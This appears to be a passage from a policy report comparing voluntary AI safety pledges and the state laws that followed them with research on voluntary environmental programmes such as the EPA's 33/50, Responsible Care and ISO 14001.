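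Outsiders will be able to check most of these dates, which is an improvement on 2023. Oddly, though, the board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the minimum standards are due, about a month after the auditors start. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes, so a committee that meets on time will probably have no audit report to read. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting, which is softer wording than it uses for the other steps.

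The standards the auditors apply may matter more than their timetable. A Pentagon assessor checks a supplier against 110 controls that the supplier did not write, whereas under the accord each company sets its own minimum standards. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but until they do, honest auditors could approve very different controls at different companies.

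### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video, and obtained a wider but looser pledge. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations as signatories. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signatures, so the lists may keep changing. The wording also differs between versions. The Canadian one calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification.

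Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion.

Signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. If they do, outsiders could compare models across companies far more easily. Developers also promised ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The promise on outside testing is weaker because developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could satisfy it by carrying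 on as before.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It contains no common limits on risk and no deadlines, whereas the Seoul commitments had one deadline and the accord now has several. The Seoul experience suggests that deadlines matter a great deal, because having one led companies to publish the documents they had promised.

Nobody can yet judge the results of either 2026 pledge, because the accord's first deadline has not passed and the Paris Call is less than a month old.

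### From pledges to statutes

California was the first state to turn part of a pledge into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, as the Seoul signers had promised to do, and the framework must also cover models used only internally. A company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework (Stelling et al.). Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

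New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to the California law. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act is due to take effect in January 2027. A bill in Illinois goes further than either law by requiring outside audits. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most powerful models. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

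| Practice | Where companies promised it | Where a law or bill requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | California; New York from 2027 |
| Report models' abilities, limits and tests | White House, 2023 | California, for new models |
| Tell governments about serious risks or incidents | White House, 2023, in general terms | California; New York from 2027 |
| Accept outside audits | White House accord, 2026 | The Illinois bill |

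The laws bind companies that never signed a pledge, and they add penalties. But a law that holds each company to its own framework gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one developer commits in its framework not to release a powerful model until outside testers have examined it, while a rival writes that it "may consider" outside testing. If both release a model without outside testing, only the first has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. California's law could therefore make the frameworks more common but less specific, unless the state or public criticism pushes companies to be more specific.

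### Did the pledges prepare the laws or delay them?

The similarities in the table suggest that pledges prepared the way for legislation. By the time California's legislature voted in 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, so nobody could plausibly call writing one impractical. The White House commitments of 2023 were explicitly a stopgap until regulation arrived, and the accord also states that its measures may one day become law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, according to Duball, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic did too.

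The case that pledges delay legislation is strongest in Washington. Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation the government's answer to a run of alarming safety failures. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A president who opposes legislation can point to the six signatures as a reason it isn't needed. Gutierrez includes the wish to prevent a statute among companies' reasons for complying, so some signers may have hoped the accord would help prevent legislation.

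The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that British ministers intended a bill to make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. The commitments supplied the content for a law, but the government repeatedly delayed the bill and had not introduced it by the end of 2025.

Congress would probably have deadlocked on AI legislation even without the company pledges. It had passed no general AI statute before the first pledge, and it has failed for more than a decade to pass a general privacy law, with or without promises from industry. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed the difficulty of reaching consensus and technology that had overtaken earlier proposals. The pledges may have given opponents of a federal law a better argument, but they did not stop California or New York from legislating.

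The pledges more clearly affected what the laws require. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill whose central duty most leading developers had already accepted in Seoul. New York likewise removed a ban on dangerous releases from its bill before enacting it. Both states' laws require companies to disclose how they manage risk, which many already did, but neither limits the risk itself.

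## What studies of older voluntary programmes found

Nobody can observe what AI companies would have done without their pledges. Researchers who study voluntary pollution programmes face the same problem, but they have much better data. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run more than 50 such programmes, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014). Since 1987, American factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the agency every year, whether or not they join a programme. The EPA publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers can compare members with non-members over many years. In most of the AI cases, nobody recorded what companies were doing before they made their pledges.

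### A target met a year early

In 1991 the EPA began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 high-priority chemicals. It called the programme 33/50 because it aimed to reduce national releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from 1988 levels. It invited about 8,100 companies in stages, starting with the 600 that released the most. About 1,300 agreed, and they had produced more than 60% of the 1988 releases.

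Companies that joined received certificates and favourable publicity. They did not have to set a numerical target and could drop out without penalty. The EPA called participation "enforcement neutral" (Innes and Sam, 2008), meaning that inspectors would neither favour companies that joined nor pursue those that refused.

National releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. But the programme measured progress from 1988, three years before the first invitations, so cuts companies made before hearing of it counted towards the target.

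### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Even with a later starting year, a fall in members' releases would not show that the programme caused it. One reason is selection, meaning that firms that join differ from those that don't. They may be more careful from the start, like the signers of the invented hiring code. But poor performers may also join because they need the advice or the good name, and their releases can fall even if they change nothing. For example, a factory that normally releases 100 tonnes a year but spills another 50 in the starting year will show a fall of one third when it returns to normal the next year.

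Free-riding members benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, which tempts each firm to leave the work to others. In a hypothetical industry, releases are falling by 30% anyway. Of 100 equally large members of a programme, 40 cut theirs by a further 20 points because of it and 60 do nothing extra. Members' releases fall by 38% on average, but the programme caused only 8 points of that, all from the 40 members.

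The threat of regulation can also reduce releases among both members and non-members. During the 1990s, federal limits were coming for hazardous air pollutants, a group that overlapped with the 17 chemicals. In a before-and-after comparison, the effect of such a threat looks like an effect of the programme. Comparing members with non-members removes this error if the threat affects both groups equally. But that comparison would also show no effect if the programme and the threat together had cut both groups' releases equally.

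### The dispute over 33/50

The first influential estimate favoured the programme. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and corrected for differences between those that joined and those that didn't. They found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also lowered companies' current return on investment, which suggests that they spent money on the programme rather than joining in name only.

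Eight years later Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*, examined companies from 19 industry groups and reached the opposite conclusion. They attributed the fall between 1991 and 1995 to a trend that was independent of the programme. (Madhu Khanna co-wrote the 1999 study, and Neha Khanna the 2007 one.)

In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (2011), Vidovic and Khanna then looked at individual factories. The EPA recognised a whole company as a participant even if only one of its factories took part, so its other factories could free-ride on that one's work. The paper's figures show how much the result depends on which groups are compared.

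| Fall in releases of the 17 chemicals, 1991–95 | Joined | Did not join | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly owned companies in the main sample | 42.4% | 43.6% | −1.2 points |
| All companies in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% | +11.4 points |
| Factories of participating companies in the main sample | 46.3% | 42.8% | +3.5 points |
| Factories of all participating companies | 52.3% | 39.5% | +12.8 points |

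The first row suggests that the programme had no effect, and the last suggests that it caused about a quarter of participants' cuts, but neither row corrects for selection. To correct for it, Vidovic and Khanna estimated how likely each factory was to join, given features such as its total emissions, and used the result to separate the effect of joining from other differences between factories that joined and those that didn't. Two of their three main models showed no statistically significant effect, while the third showed a reduction.

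The lack of a significant effect does not rule out a large benefit, because only 126 of the 2,034 factories in the main sample had joined and the estimates are imprecise. In the first model, the best estimate is that participating factories released about 43% less in a given year than they otherwise would have, but the 95% margin of error runs from about 75% less to 29% more. A check on 8,583 factories, 792 of them participants, also found no significant effect.

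*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012), again co-authored by Madhu Khanna, also used factory-level data. It found that participants cut their releases significantly faster, although the effect was weaker under some conditions. Vidovic and Khanna had applied an earlier version of that method to their own data and found that participants' releases, if anything, rose. They counted three earlier studies on each side of the question of whether the programme had worked. More than 20 years after it began, researchers using factory-level data from compulsory reporting still disagreed.

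The evidence that participants changed their methods is somewhat better. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* follows about 12,000 factories until 2013. While the programme ran, participants adopted more measures than other factories, both to avoid creating waste and to recycle or treat it. After it ended in 1995, they kept their lead in recycling, recovery and treatment, but not in preventing pollution at its source, which was what the EPA had mainly wanted.

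### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion had turned against the whole industry, so the Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to work on reducing waste, for instance, but it chose how much and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

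King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's releases from its size and type and measured how far its actual releases were above or below the prediction.

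Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but this result is less certain. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The safer conclusion is that the study found no sign that membership sped up improvement.

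After 1990, members improved no faster than they had before, while non-members began to improve faster. The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have made the programme look successful. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it, but their data cannot confirm this. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their releases more carefully.

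### ISO 14001 and outside auditors

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes management procedures but sets no pollution limits. A factory reviews its environmental practices, writes a plan, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. It may declare its own compliance, but a certificate requires an outside audit, with further audits every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

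In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified American factories with more than 3,500 uncertified ones. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each factory as breaking clean air rules. After adjusting for earlier violations, inspections and each factory's likelihood of becoming certified, they estimated that certification reduced this share by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

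The unadjusted gap was much smaller. Certified factories were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical adjustment, which implies that certified factories would have been out of compliance nearly 19% of the time without certification. That is plausible, since factories with middling records were the most likely to seek certification, but it depends on the model being right. The raw figures also conflict with the article's table, which puts the average for all factories at 11.4%. Since 96% of factories were uncertified, that average should be close to 12.5%.

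A companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work without government regulation behind it. They also lacked data on which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, so those programmes may explain some of the difference.

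### Audits, expulsion and public data

ISO 14001 and Responsible Care both asked for management systems, but only ISO 14001 certification required outside audits during the years studied. Regulators and factory managers told Potoski and Prakash that the audits discouraged members from shirking. The two programmes differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot prove that audits caused the difference in results. Responsible Care added outside audits in 2002. Among the AI-related cases, the Pentagon's certification of contractors, before its suspension, was the most similar to these audited programmes.

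In 2008 Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined studies covering more than 30,000 firms and found that, overall, participants in voluntary programmes did not improve more than non-participants. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective*, pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that the strictness of a programme's rules determined whether participants' environmental performance improved. Strict programmes can therefore work even when the average effect across all programmes is zero. But strict programmes may also attract more committed firms, which might have improved anyway, and pooling studies does not correct for this if the original studies didn't.

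Responsible Care's sponsors could in theory expel a member but had not done so when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body, which twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. An industry body can be much firmer when a regulator is ready to act on its findings. AI developers have no equivalent regulator in the United States, although California can now fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks.

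Public data may have caused some of the cuts in toxic releases credited to 33/50. The EPA launched the programme shortly after it first published the Toxics Release Inventory, and companies may have cut releases because neighbours and journalists could now look them up. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes how companies named prominently in an advertisement about leading polluters immediately went to the EPA and promised to improve. Voluntary disclosure is less reliable. Vidovic and Khanna cite research showing that companies disclosed strategically to a government register of greenhouse gas cuts, and that the cuts they reported might be no more than greenwash. The safety reports that developers of automated vehicles choose to publish have the same weakness, whereas NHTSA's compulsory crash reports are more like the Toxics Release Inventory.

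### What cannot be counted

Pollution is easier to measure than AI safety, though measuring it still requires judgement. The toxicity weights that King and Lenox used had a correlation of only 0.43 with a newer set that the EPA was developing, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Still, researchers could start from pounds of named chemicals, whereas there is no agreed unit for adding up a developer's safety tests, its protection of model weights and its handling of dangerous requests.

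The small number of companies also makes AI commitments harder to study. King and Lenox's study covered thousands of facilities, but only 16 companies initially made the Seoul commitments, and six signed the 2026 accord. Most leading American developers have signed at least one agreement, so few similar companies remain for comparison. The scores for the 2023 White House commitments cover only one date.

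King and Lenox measured firms' performance by their routine releases instead of their accidents, which happen too seldom to reveal much. The harms that worry people most about frontier models are also rare or have not happened, but finding a substitute measure is harder. A factory's yearly emissions are at least a real harm, while a developer's published safety tests may provide little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

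These methods would suit some of the other cases better. Thousands of insurers operate in the United States, and states adopted the bulletin on insurers' use of AI at different dates or not at all. If regulators in every state collected the same figures on denied claims, successful appeals and complaints, researchers could check whether insurers changed course after their state adopted the bulletin. Insurers that operate nationwide would still make the comparison less clear. King and Lenox remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because outsiders could not get the data, but insurance regulators already have the legal power to demand it.
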